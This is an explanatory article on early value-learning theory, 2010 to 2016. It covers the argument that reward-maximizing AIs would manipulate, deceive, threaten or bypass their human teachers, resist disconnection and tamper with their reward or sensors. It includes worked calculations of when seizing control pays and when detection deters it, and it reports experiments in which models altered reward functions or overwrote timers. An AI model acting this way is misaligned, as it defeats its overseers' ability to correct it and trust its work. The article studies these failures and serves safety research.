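# Why AIs that learn values might manipulate their human teachers: the early work, 2010 to 2016

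## What does it mean for an AI to learn its goals from people?

Value learning is the problem of building an artificial intelligence that learns what people value and then acts on it. In ordinary programming, the designer states the goal in advance. Between 2010 and 2016 a small group of theorists, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Australian National University, analyzed a difficulty with value learning. The people who supply the goals are also part of the world the AI acts on, so it can sometimes score better by controlling, deceiving or changing those people than by doing what they want.

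### Agents, rewards and utility

In this literature, an agent is any system that acts and observes in turn. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, divides its operation into numbered cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action, such as a limb movement. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then returns an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The agent's history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and its policy is the rule that picks the next action from that history. Nonzero rewards can be rare. For example, a chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 after every other move.

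Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error to act so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. In the more familiar kind of machine learning, a program learns from a set of labelled examples, whereas a reinforcement learner's actions help determine what data it sees next. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis on software versions of such agents, treats this difference as central to the subject.

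The agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it compares expected totals, which it calculates by multiplying each possible total reward by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a household robot can sweep the floor, which earns 10 points with probability 0.9, or mop it, which earns 20 points with probability 0.6. If the job fails, the robot gets nothing. Sweeping has an expected reward of 9 and mopping has an expected reward of 12, so a reward maximizer, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected total reward, will mop.

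A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes or whole histories, and it need not depend on the reward signal. An agent's utility function could count clean plates, for example. Expected utility is calculated the same way as expected reward. Formally, as Aslanides notes, the reward maximizer is a special case whose utility function depends only on the latest reward. The distinction matters because something other than clean plates can also produce a high reward.

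Hutter's scheme treats a teacher, the person whose rewards, answers or actions tell the agent what to value, as part of the environment. Hutter expected that humans would eventually be the environment an agent communicates with, and explained that reward flows only one way because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". But under the same definitions, the agent's actions can change the environment, including the people who dictate what is good.

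### Updating beliefs

An agent that does not know its environment or what its teacher wants needs a way to learn from evidence. Most of the early papers use Bayesian updating, in which the agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis. After an observation, it multiplies each probability by how likely the observation would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

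Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its owner wants the papers on the desk filed or left alone, so it gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. It files one paper and the owner says thank you. An owner who wants the papers filed would say this 80% of the time, and one who wants them left alone would say it 20% of the time, out of politeness. The robot multiplies the probability of each possibility by the matching chance of a thank-you, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for filing and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for leaving the papers alone. Dividing 0.4 by the sum of the two, 0.5, gives a new probability of 0.8 that the owner wants the papers filed. A second thank-you raises it to about 0.94.

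Silence after the first paper would have lowered the probability to 0.2 instead. At the start, the robot considers thanks and silence equally likely, so its average future belief is 0.5, the same as its starting belief. A robot that updates this way can expect to become better informed, but not to push its own belief towards filing.

A hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes, so designers of general agents try to give every hypothesis at least a little probability.

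### AIXI, the idealised reward maximizer

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines reward maximization with Bayesian updating and assumes unlimited computing power. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could turn the agent's actions into observations and rewards, so each is a complete account of how the world works. Shorter programs start with more weight. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about one millionth. AIXI discards any program whose output conflicts with what has happened. For each possible action, it then calculates the total reward that would follow under every remaining program over the rest of its life, assuming the best available choice at every later step. It takes the action with the highest weighted average.

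Theorists call AIXI optimal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues explain in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that this means no other agent gets a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. For example, Bill Hibbard pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though Google's self-driving software would do worse than AIXI at everything unrelated to driving. Aslanides also reports two negative results. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI can stop exploring too soon to find the best policy, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of starting weights can lock it into poor behaviour.

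No machine can run AIXI, because the calculation is incomputable, but researchers have built rough approximations. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes one that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified poker without being told the rules. The agents Aslanides wrote run in a web browser and mostly explore a grid ten squares wide.

Reasoning about AIXI is useful because it can show that a fault lies in the goal. If an agent with unlimited computing power and the widest range of hypotheses would still gain by tricking its teacher, then faster chips and better learning will not fix the problem, since neither changes what the agent maximizes. The argument cannot show that any given system will trick its teacher, because a real system may be unable to plan the trick, may never discover it in training, or may not be maximizing reward at all. Genewein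 and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not provide a design for a combustion engine. They regard it as an open question how far today's models, after training with reinforcement learning, have learned to make decisions in a way that resembles AIXI's.

The idealisation also places the agent outside its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without considering that the game could alter the player. AIXI therefore cannot properly consider that someone might edit its program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI also cannot correctly model a world that contains a second AIXI, because its hypotheses cover only environments simpler than itself. These gaps weaken conclusions about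 self-modification more than conclusions about teachers. If a program could in principle reproduce how a person behaves, then AIXI's hypotheses cover people and the effects of lying to them.

### Why designers want values to be learned

A designer can write the goal of chess in one line, but nobody can do that for most of what people want from a machine. Hutter held that AI systems should be useful to humans, and observed that we don't know the right utility function or the environment in advance, except in special cases.

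Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that no satisfactory definition of human values exists to program into a machine. People choose inconsistently, which undermines the obvious candidate, a utility function inferred from their choices. They also have desires they would rather not have. An addict, for example, may want a drug and wish not to want it. A list of present preferences also does not settle new cases. American law once gave landowners unlimited control of the space above their land. After aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1946. A machine that held only the old rule, without the reasons behind it, would have had no basis for revising it.

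The alternative is to let the machine learn from people. The early papers consider three main kinds of feedback:

- Rewards. A person, or a program acting for a person, sends a number after the agent acts. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, whose reward would combine its own condition, such as its battery level, with praise and punishment from teachers. He thought rather crude teachers would do, as long as their rewards leaned in the right direction.
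- Answers to questions. The agent asks whether it should file the papers and updates on the reply. The person need not wait for a mistake before correcting it, but the agent chooses when to ask and how to word the question.
- Demonstrations. The agent watches a person act and infers what the person wants, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. The inference can go wrong even when nobody interferes. Sotala cites an experiment in which young children knew they would receive the treats on whichever tray they did not point at. Three-year-olds frequently pointed at the fuller tray anyway, and an observer who took the pointing at face value would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

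An agent can use any of these in two ways. It can try to collect the feedback itself, as a reward maximizer does with its numbers, or it can treat the feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants. A value learner does the second. It is uncertain which utility function is correct and updates its beliefs from experience, as the filing robot did.

### Three things an agent could interfere with

Suppose a robot cleans a kitchen while its owner is at work. In the evening the owner looks at the kitchen and enters a score from 0 to 10 on a phone, which sends it to the robot. The robot can get a 10 by cleaning the kitchen, but it can also get one in three other ways.

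The robot can interfere with the signal. Suppose the owner sees dirty pans and enters a 2, but the robot has altered its receiver so that every score arrives as a 10. The owner still knows the state of the kitchen and wants it clean, but the robot receives the wrong score. Threats also interfere with the signal, because an owner who enters a 10 out of fear still thinks the pans are dirty.

The robot can interfere with the owner's beliefs about what happened. For example, it might hide the dirty pans in a cupboard. The owner sees a bare worktop and sincerely enters a 10, which arrives unaltered. The owner has the same standards as before but wrongly believes the pans have been washed.

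The robot can also interfere with the owner's preferences. Over several months, it talks the owner out of caring about clean kitchens. The owner now looks at the dirty pans, understands what the robot did and did not do, and enters a 10. The signal is accurate and the owner's belief is true, but the robot has changed the standard it was supposed to meet.

Each of these calls for a different defence. A tamper-proof receiver would prevent altered scores but not hidden pans. A camera in the cupboard would expose the hidden pans but would not help if the owner had stopped minding them. Changed preferences are also the hardest to express in the usual mathematics. As Sotala observes, the standard utility-function model of a person does not describe how values change, so a model that gives the human one fixed utility function cannot represent a robot altering that function.

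The early papers often don't distinguish between the three. Hutter's list of questions about his humanoid robot has one entry for hacking the reward system and another that reads "Manipulate or threaten teacher to give more reward". The second entry covers lying, persuasion and intimidation. Later work used "reward corruption" for any difference between the reward an agent observes and the true reward, whatever the cause. Such broad categories are convenient for proofs, but they can make a remedy for one kind of interference look like a remedy for all of them.

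### Main works, 2010 to 2017

- 2010: Stuart Armstrong's *Utility Indifference* proposes adjusting an agent's utility function so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a chosen event.
- 2011: Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* criticises reward maximizers and proposes value learners in their place.
- 2011: Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* asks what idealised agents would do if they could rewrite their own observations.
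- 2012: Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* defines utility over the agent's learned model of the world.
- 2015: Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* describes agents that use their present values to steer which values they will learn.
- 2015: *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong, asks how to build an agent that does not resist correction.
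- 2016: Tom Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* treats reward as evidence about the true utility function.
- 2016: *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models human and robot as partners who share a reward function that only the human knows.
- 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, presents the gaming of rewards as a research problem for mainstream machine learning.
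- 2017: *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt and colleagues, studies what an agent can learn when its observed rewards may be false.
- 2017: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, trains neural networks on people's comparisons between pairs of short video clips.

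## Why would a reward maximizer try to control the people who reward it?

A sufficiently capable reward maximizer will influence its teacher whenever that is an easier way to get a high score than doing the work. In his 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might increase their rewards by psychologically manipulating their human teachers or by threatening them. He considered this a general problem with any intelligence superior to humans. He was less worried about agents tampering directly with their own reward signal, because he expected an agent whose reward served its survival to resist that, much as most people avoid hard drugs.

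According to *Delusion Box*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's encyclopedia, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

### Dewey's argument

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) turned this into an argument against using reinforcement learning to build very intelligent agents. He was considering I. J. Good's theory of an intelligence explosion, in which machines repeatedly improve themselves. If that happened, how well the world served human values would depend on the machines' goals. His argument has four premises, which the kitchen robot and its evening score can illustrate.

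1. The agent's final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is reward. The owner wanted a clean kitchen, but the definition of the agent mentions only the score.
2. Human goals matter to the agent only while reward depends on them. The owner has arranged for clean pans to produce high scores, so the robot cleans pans as a means to a score.
3. The agent gains by breaking that dependence. Honest scores are limited by how hard the work is and how generous the owner feels. A robot that controls the score can have a 10 every evening.
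4. Greater intelligence makes the dependence easier to break. A more capable robot can consider more plans and predict its owner better.

Dewey concluded that such agents "will often work at cross-purposes to us". The argument also implies that good behaviour in testing is weak evidence that an agent wants what we want. A robot that can't yet control its score has to clean the kitchen to score well, so it behaves like a robot that wants the kitchen clean.

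Premise 1 is true of a reward maximizer by definition, but training with rewards may not produce a reward maximizer. Premise 3 is less certain, because it depends on how much the agent must give up to gain control and how likely the attempt is to fail.

Early readers mostly accepted the argument but disputed the proposed solution. Tyler (2011) opened a newsgroup discussion about a draft of the paper, in which Curt Welch agreed that very intelligent reward maximizers would seize their rewards. He objected, however, that Dewey's replacement, the observation-utility agent, must also calculate its values in hardware that it could alter.

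### Five ways to control a teacher

"Control" covers several tactics, which pay under different conditions.

- Persuading. The robot talks the owner into lower standards. This pays when the owner is open to argument and the change lasts, because one conversation then raises every later score. It requires no special access, and the owner may not even object to it.
- Deceiving. The robot hides the dirty pans. This pays when faking a result is cheaper than achieving it and the owner rarely checks. The robot usually has to deceive the owner again for each new score, and each time it risks discovery.
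- Bribing. The robot offers the owner something in return for a high score. The owner knows that the pans are dirty. This pays when the offer costs less than the work, and it is most likely to succeed with a teacher who scores on someone else's behalf, such as an employee of the company that owns the kitchen.
- Threatening. The robot promises harm if the score is low. This pays only if the threat is credible and the owner can't switch the robot off first, so a weak agent has little use for it.
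- Bypassing. The robot sends itself the score. This pays when it can reach the receiver and the owner can't easily repair it. The robot no longer needs the owner's cooperation, but it now has a reason to keep the owner away from the equipment.

Any agent that can communicate can try to persuade or deceive its teacher, but it needs power over people or machinery to threaten or bypass the teacher. An agent that gained abilities gradually could therefore be misleading its teacher well before it could bypass them.

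### When control pays

As an invented example, suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.8 per step through honest work. If it instead spends 10 steps taking control, it earns nothing during those steps and 1 per step afterward. Over N steps, honest work earns 0.8N and taking control earns N − 10, so taking control earns more when N is greater than 50.

| Steps the agent plans for | Total from honest work | Total from taking control |
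|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 10 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 990 |

An agent that plans only 20 steps ahead will work honestly, even if it knows exactly how to take control. So will an agent that plans indefinitely but discounts the future steeply. Honest work is worth more if the agent values each step at 97% of the one before, but control is worth more at 98%.

The chance of failure also matters. Suppose an agent that fails loses only the 10 steps and then returns to honest work. If attempts succeed half the time, trying to take control yields more expected reward than honest work over any horizon longer than 90 steps. If they succeed one time in ten, the horizon must be longer than 410 steps. A long-lived agent would therefore try even a plan that was likely to fail if nobody punished failure. Now suppose the owner permanently switches off any agent that fails, so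 it receives no further reward. Over 100 steps, an attempt must have at least an 89% chance of success to be worth making, and the required chance stays above 80% however long the horizon. An owner who catches at least one attempt in five can therefore deter this agent altogether, though the agent has a reason to work honestly until its chances improve.

Giving the agent more reward for honest work only delays the point at which control earns more in total. If honest work earns 0.95 a step, control earns more after 200 steps, and at 0.99 it earns more after 1,000. A teacher could remove the gain from control by giving full reward at every step, but then the reward would no longer distinguish good work from bad.

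The example also qualifies premise 4. A more intelligent agent might take control in 2 steps instead of 10, which would lower the threshold from 50 steps to 10. But it might also be better at the job, and if that raised its honest reward to 0.98 per step, the threshold would instead rise to 100. Greater intelligence makes control more attractive only if it reduces the time needed to take control proportionally more than it reduces the gap between honest reward and full reward. For an agent that plans over a very long future, though, any gap is enough to make control worthwhile.

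### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) examined the extreme case, in which control takes no effort. They gave idealised agents based on AIXI a device that could rewrite whatever the agents observed, and asked which of them would use it.

In their model, the environment has two parts, an inner environment that stands for the ordinary world and the delusion box. The inner environment produces an observation, which the box can change before it reaches the agent. Each of the agent's actions also has two parts, an ordinary action in the inner environment and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, and nothing in the inner environment can see its program. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to give the box's existence whatever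 probability the argument needs.

They considered four agents, which differ in what they value and how they weight the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it programs the box to replace that reward with 1. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box is worth more than P per step, since the agent gets full reward if the box is real. Not using it is worth less than P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which generously assumes that honest work would earn full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r). If the honest reward is 0.8, this happens by the time the agent is about 83% sure that the box exists, and if it is 0.5, by about 67%.

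The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, only once, when its observations meet a set goal, and each step of delay halves that value. It programs the box to show it the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. If it could fake success in 3 steps or achieve it honestly in 10, it would use the box as long as it thought the probability that the box works was above 1/128, which is less than 1%.

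The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. The world is hard to predict, so the agent has the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It already knows what it set the box to show, so it can't learn about the inner environment from the box's output. Ring and Orseau argue that the ideal version of this agent, which already knows its environment, would not use the box consistently, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, its utility function does not include what people want, and it could learn as much from an upset teacher as from a satisfied one.

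Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements" and support them with "arguments", because they did not have rigorous proofs for all of them. The behaviour of the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents suggests that reward maximizers are not the only agents with this problem. Any agent whose score depends only on its observations can do well by controlling them.

The delusion box contains no person, so it models only bypassing, not the other four tactics. A real teacher is harder to control because they can notice, resist and retaliate. But a teacher who enters a 10 whatever happens is as useful to the agent as the box, because nothing in the agent's definition makes it prefer an honest 10.

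### Why the agent would not stop there

Dewey pointed out that an agent with full control of its reward does not become satisfied and idle. It maximizes total reward over its future, so it still gains from making the reward last. For example, if there is a 1% chance at each step that someone will disconnect the agent for good, it can expect about 100 more steps of reward. If it reduces that chance to 0.1%, it can expect about 1,000. The people most likely to disconnect it are the ones it was supposed to serve, so it has a reason to control them.

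Ring and Orseau reached a similar result by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. They compared a survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original program intact, with a reinforcement-learning agent that has a delusion box. In their example, the only possible replacement for the agent's program is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the reward to 0. The original program keeps the reward at 1 while it runs, so the agent gets full reward at every step only if its program stays intact. The ideal reward maximizer therefore behaves exactly like the ideal survival agent. They argue that this holds more generally under reasonable circumstances, but the exact equivalence is for this special case.

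This result also weakens Hutter's comparison with drugs. A drug user loses some ability to reason and to notice danger. The reinforcement-learning agent can falsify the reward and leave the rest of each observation unchanged, so it can still see threats coming. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might first find somewhere safe to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

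Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought this argument to a wider readership under the name wireheading. Bostrom argues that an AI that has seized its reward signal could always find a use for more resources, because another backup or layer of defence might slightly reduce the chance of losing the signal.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, an early survey, drew nearly the opposite conclusion: the reinforcement learners of its day might never become superintelligent, because an agent that does not model itself can't protect or improve its own hardware. This objection applies to AIXI, which treats itself as outside the world. It is weaker against the claim that an agent would protect whatever delivers its reward, because even AIXI treats those things, including the owner and the owner's phone, as part of its environment.

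### Does training with rewards produce a reward maximizer?

AIXI maximizes reward because Hutter defined it that way. By contrast, the common policy-gradient methods for training neural networks record the rewards that follow a network's actions and adjust the network so that the actions that led to high reward become more likely. The trained network then acts on whatever tendencies this process has produced.

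Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2022 that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it but need not give the system the goal of getting reward. He defended this objection again in *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever led the robot to spot and pick up rubbish. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, training has not strengthened button-pressing. The robot may later understand that it could press the button, but that doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish. If it cares about collecting rubbish, it then has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner also compares training with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly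 care about other things.

If Turner is right, premise 1 of Dewey's argument may fail for trained systems even though it holds for AIXI. Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but sees no reason to think that better training makes real systems more like AIXI. Selecting systems for high reward also selects them for whatever else accompanies high reward in training, such as putting rubbish in the bin, so selection alone cannot determine whether a system will pursue reward or one of these other things.

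The objection is strongest for policy-gradient methods, which Turner had in mind. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target*, a forum question about the dispute, records the pseudonymous writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A system that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the best one is much closer to AIXI. Many systems combine learned habits with planning, so the answer may depend on how much of a system's behaviour comes from planning.

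### The argument from uncertainty about reward

Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne gave a different argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagined a box that displays a number for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could hypothesize that its reward is the number on the display or that it is the number the camera sees. The designers intend the first, but the agent's experience fits both because the two numbers have always matched. The agent can test which is correct by holding a paper with a high number on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned that controlling the camera is enough to get a high reward.

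For the kitchen robot, the corresponding hypotheses are that reward depends on the owner's approval and that it depends on the number the phone sends. A robot that tests them has a reason to interfere with the phone at least once. It would then learn that reward depends on the number, which gives it a reason to keep interfering.

This part of the argument uses four assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person does.
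- It understands the costs and benefits of learning and probably acts rationally on them.
- It has no large built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended.
- The experiment that would distinguish the hypotheses is cheap.

Designers could intervene at each assumption. For example, they could try to build in a bias towards the intended hypothesis, or penalize experiments by switching off an agent that tampers with the camera. The second measure has the same problem as in the worked example, because it deters the agent only while the agent expects someone to catch it.

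Cohen and his co-authors add two assumptions to link tampering to catastrophe. The first is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The second is that an advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any winnable contest. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as competition for resources such as energy, in which the agent leaves people none for growing food. The agent would use the energy to protect its reward, as Dewey's self-rewarding agent would.

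Turner's objection applies here too, and the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses it. Elsewhere, Cohen has answered that an agent's deeper motives do not matter. He argues that a system that can play many unfamiliar video games well has to work out from its rewards what counts as success in each and pursue it, so it is deliberately seeking reward, whatever its reason for doing so. Critics replied that an agent can work out where reward comes from without seeking it. A monk may correctly predict that a drug would feel better than meditation and still decline it, and a player who enjoys games may have no interest in points from cheating.

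The critics are right that forming a hypothesis about reward does not determine how an agent acts on it. Cohen's reply is stronger when rewards are the agent's only information about what it should do, as in an unfamiliar game. An agent that already has other goals can treat reward as just another fact about the world.

### Later replies

Turner has since withdrawn part of his case. In 2022 he argued that training could hardly strengthen a system's thoughts about reward, because he assumed the system would know nothing about reward early in training. Language models, however, learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers direct reward-seeking more likely than he did, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He distinguishes it from specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well,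 such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. He says frontier models often do this, but that it does not show they value the reward signal. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment, first reported in 2024, in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He acknowledges that no experiment has yet tested for reward-seeking without tampering.

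Some people who replied to Turner found the distinction hard to make. One described a model that was told to minimise a function's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended, although he doubted that o3 would short-circuit its reward if it could. A third questioned whether the distinction matters much in practice, since a deployed system may have no reward signal to overwrite. Someone answered that systems that keep learning after release might well have one.

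Turner's objection undermines predictions that trained systems will seize their reward channels more than it undermines predictions that they will mislead the people who judge them. Only an agent that values the reward signal itself has a direct reason to bypass the teacher and write its own score. But an agent that wants its work to pass inspection can gain by deceiving the inspector, even if it doesn't care about the signal.

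## Does an agent that scores outcomes itself avoid the problem?

An agent that scores outcomes with its own utility function has no reason to seize a reward signal, because it doesn't use one. But it will still manipulate people if that raises the score. Dewey proposed such an agent in *Learning What to Value* as an alternative to the reward maximizer. It is called an observation-utility agent because it applies a utility function to its whole history of actions and observations.

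### One change to the formula

Both agents choose as AIXI does, by taking the action with the highest expected value. In the formulas below, h is a complete history up to the agent's last step m, and P(h | a) is its probability if the agent takes action a now and chooses well at every later step. At step k, the two calculations are:

- Reward maximizer: value of a = Σ P(h | a) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)
- Observation-utility agent: value of a = Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

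Σ sums over all the histories, and rₖ is the reward at step k. The only change is that U(h), the utility function's score for the whole history, replaces the sum of future rewards.

Suppose the kitchen robot can either wash the pans or alter its receiver so that the owner's score arrives as a 10. Washing works 90% of the time, and the owner enters an 8 for clean pans and a 2 for dirty ones. A reward maximizer expects 7.4 from washing and 10 from altering the receiver, so it alters the receiver. An agent that instead maximizes a utility function U, which is 1 if the pans end up clean and 0 if they don't, washes the pans, because washing has an expected utility of 0.9 and altering the receiver has an expected utility of 0.

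Since a utility function can also simply add up rewards, the new formula helps only if U counts something else.

### Why the agent would not fool itself

Dewey argued that this agent would not rewrite its utility function. Suppose the robot considers replacing U with a rule that gives every history full marks. It must score that plan with its current U. After the change it would have no reason to wash anything, so the plan leads to dirty pans and a score of 0. The argument assumes that U gives no credit for the score itself. If a designer had written U as "the number in the robot's score register is high", the robot would gain by writing a high number there.

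He applied the same reasoning to memory. The robot could replace its record of dirty pans with a record of clean ones, but it would then leave the pans in the sink, and the present U gives that outcome a 0. This works only if U scores the history that actually occurs, including the memory edit, rather than the version stored afterward.

Sensor tampering is a harder case. One early reader pointed out that an agent that scores its observations could put a video screen in front of its own cameras. Dewey answered that a well-designed U takes into account how reliable the sensors are. The tampering is part of the history, so U can discount later sensor readings.

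For example, suppose U is 10 times the probability, given the history, that the kitchen is clean. If the robot washes the pans and its camera shows a clean kitchen, that probability might be 95%, so the score is 9.5. If the robot tapes a photograph of a clean kitchen over the lens, the image is no longer evidence about the kitchen, and the score might be 0.5. But if the designers accounted for blocked lenses and forgot about lighting, the robot could also score 9.5 by dimming the lights until the camera no longer picked up the dirt.

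So this claim requires much more of U than the other two do. U must account for every form of tampering the agent can devise, and a more capable agent can devise more. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box because its utility function didn't account for tampering at all.

### The 2011 dispute

Several early readers doubted that Dewey had described a different kind of agent. In the newsgroup thread *Learning What to Value*, Welch objected that any physical version of the agent amounts to two machines. One calculates the expected value of each action, and the other picks actions that maximize the first machine's output. The second machine is then a reward maximizer that can tamper with the first. In Welch's view, calling the first machine part of the agent instead of part of the environment changes nothing.

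Tim Tyler answered that the evaluator's location makes some difference. Designers can wire the goal directly into an agent that contains its own evaluator, whereas an agent with an external evaluator has to work out the goal from a stream of rewards. But Tyler thought agents with internal evaluators would probably wirehead anyway unless their designers took special care. As a precaution, Welch suggested entangling the value calculation with the rest of the machine so thoroughly that the agent could not seize the calculation without breaking the rest.

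Bill Hibbard raised a mathematical version of the objection. If the reward at the last step is the utility of the whole history and every earlier reward is zero, a reward maximizer would behave exactly like an observation-utility agent.

Dewey replied that rewards in this framework come from the environment, so a designer can't define a quantity inside the agent and call it reward. A reward maximizer may manipulate its rewarder because its goal is to receive high rewards. An observation-utility agent tries to bring about futures that score highly under its current utility function, not to maximize the score it will later assign. He conceded that his account of wireheading was not yet convincing.

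Welch was right that the hardware exists and that a capable agent might be able to alter it. Whether the agent would gain by altering it depends on how the two machines are connected. If the second machine predicts what number the first will output tomorrow and tries to make that number large, Welch's argument holds. If it instead uses the first machine today to score predictions of what will happen tomorrow, then altering the first machine only spoils tomorrow's work, as Dewey said. Both designs are possible, and the term "utility maximizer" could describe either.

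### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues made the distinction precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They were examining Steve Omohundro's 2008 claim that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. In their model, every action combines an ordinary action in the world with a choice of the utility function (or policy) that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change at any time, which deliberately overstates what real systems can do. The researchers measure the agent's performance by its original utility function.

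One example is a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface and gets reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets the program send a certain command, instead of a move, that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum.

What the program does depends on how it evaluates this option. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now, whatever it does to itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how its modified self would play. With invented numbers, suppose the program now wins 60% of its games and would win 5% if it stopped caring about the result. Its expected utility per game is then:

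| Agent | If it keeps its utility function | If it sets utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Everitt and his co-authors proved that this pattern is general. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the constant utility function is an optimal policy. After the change, it may act only to survive and keep its perfect score. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it might damage itself by accident. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy makes only harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard had shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent's goals unchanged, but this also holds for the ignorant agent. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, including those that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

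The utility function doesn't need a penalty for self-modification. But the agent must know how each modification would affect its later behaviour, and the model assumes that it does. Everitt and colleagues said the next problem to solve was how an agent could learn these effects.

In these terms, Dewey's agent is realistic as long as it can foresee the effects of changing itself, and Welch's machine is hedonistic. The theorem supports Dewey on rewriting U but does not cover changes to sensors. According to a footnote in the paper, the realistic chess program might still alter the chessboard software so that it reports wins that never happened.

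### Utility over a model of the world

To address this remaining gap, Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then applies the utility function to that model instead of to its observations.

The kitchen robot's model might include a sink, six pans and a camera, along with how the camera produces images. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance that the pans are dirty. If the robot tapes a photograph over the lens, its model now includes a photograph in front of the camera but still gives a 90% chance that the pans are dirty, so the robot gains nothing. It also loses information it needs to plan its washing, which gives it a reason to keep the camera clear. Hibbard's utility function does not need to list every such trick, because the agent can tell from its own understanding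 of cause and effect that covering the lens does not change the pans.

The utility function is hard to connect to the model because designers have to write it before the agent has learned anything. They must describe pans in a way that will match some part of a model that doesn't exist yet. If the model is an arbitrary computer program, as in AIXI, it may predict the camera images perfectly and still have no separate component that corresponds to a pan. If the description matches the wrong component, such as the one that represents images of pans, the robot still ends up falsifying its observations. Hibbard accepted that these descriptions are assumptions about the environment, and that the approach therefore can't work in every possible environment, but he expected it to work for agents designed to act in the physical world.

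Outside this small literature, the survey *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cited Dewey and Hibbard when it set aside reward maximizers and assumed that an advanced AI would have a utility function over states of affairs.

### Someone must write U

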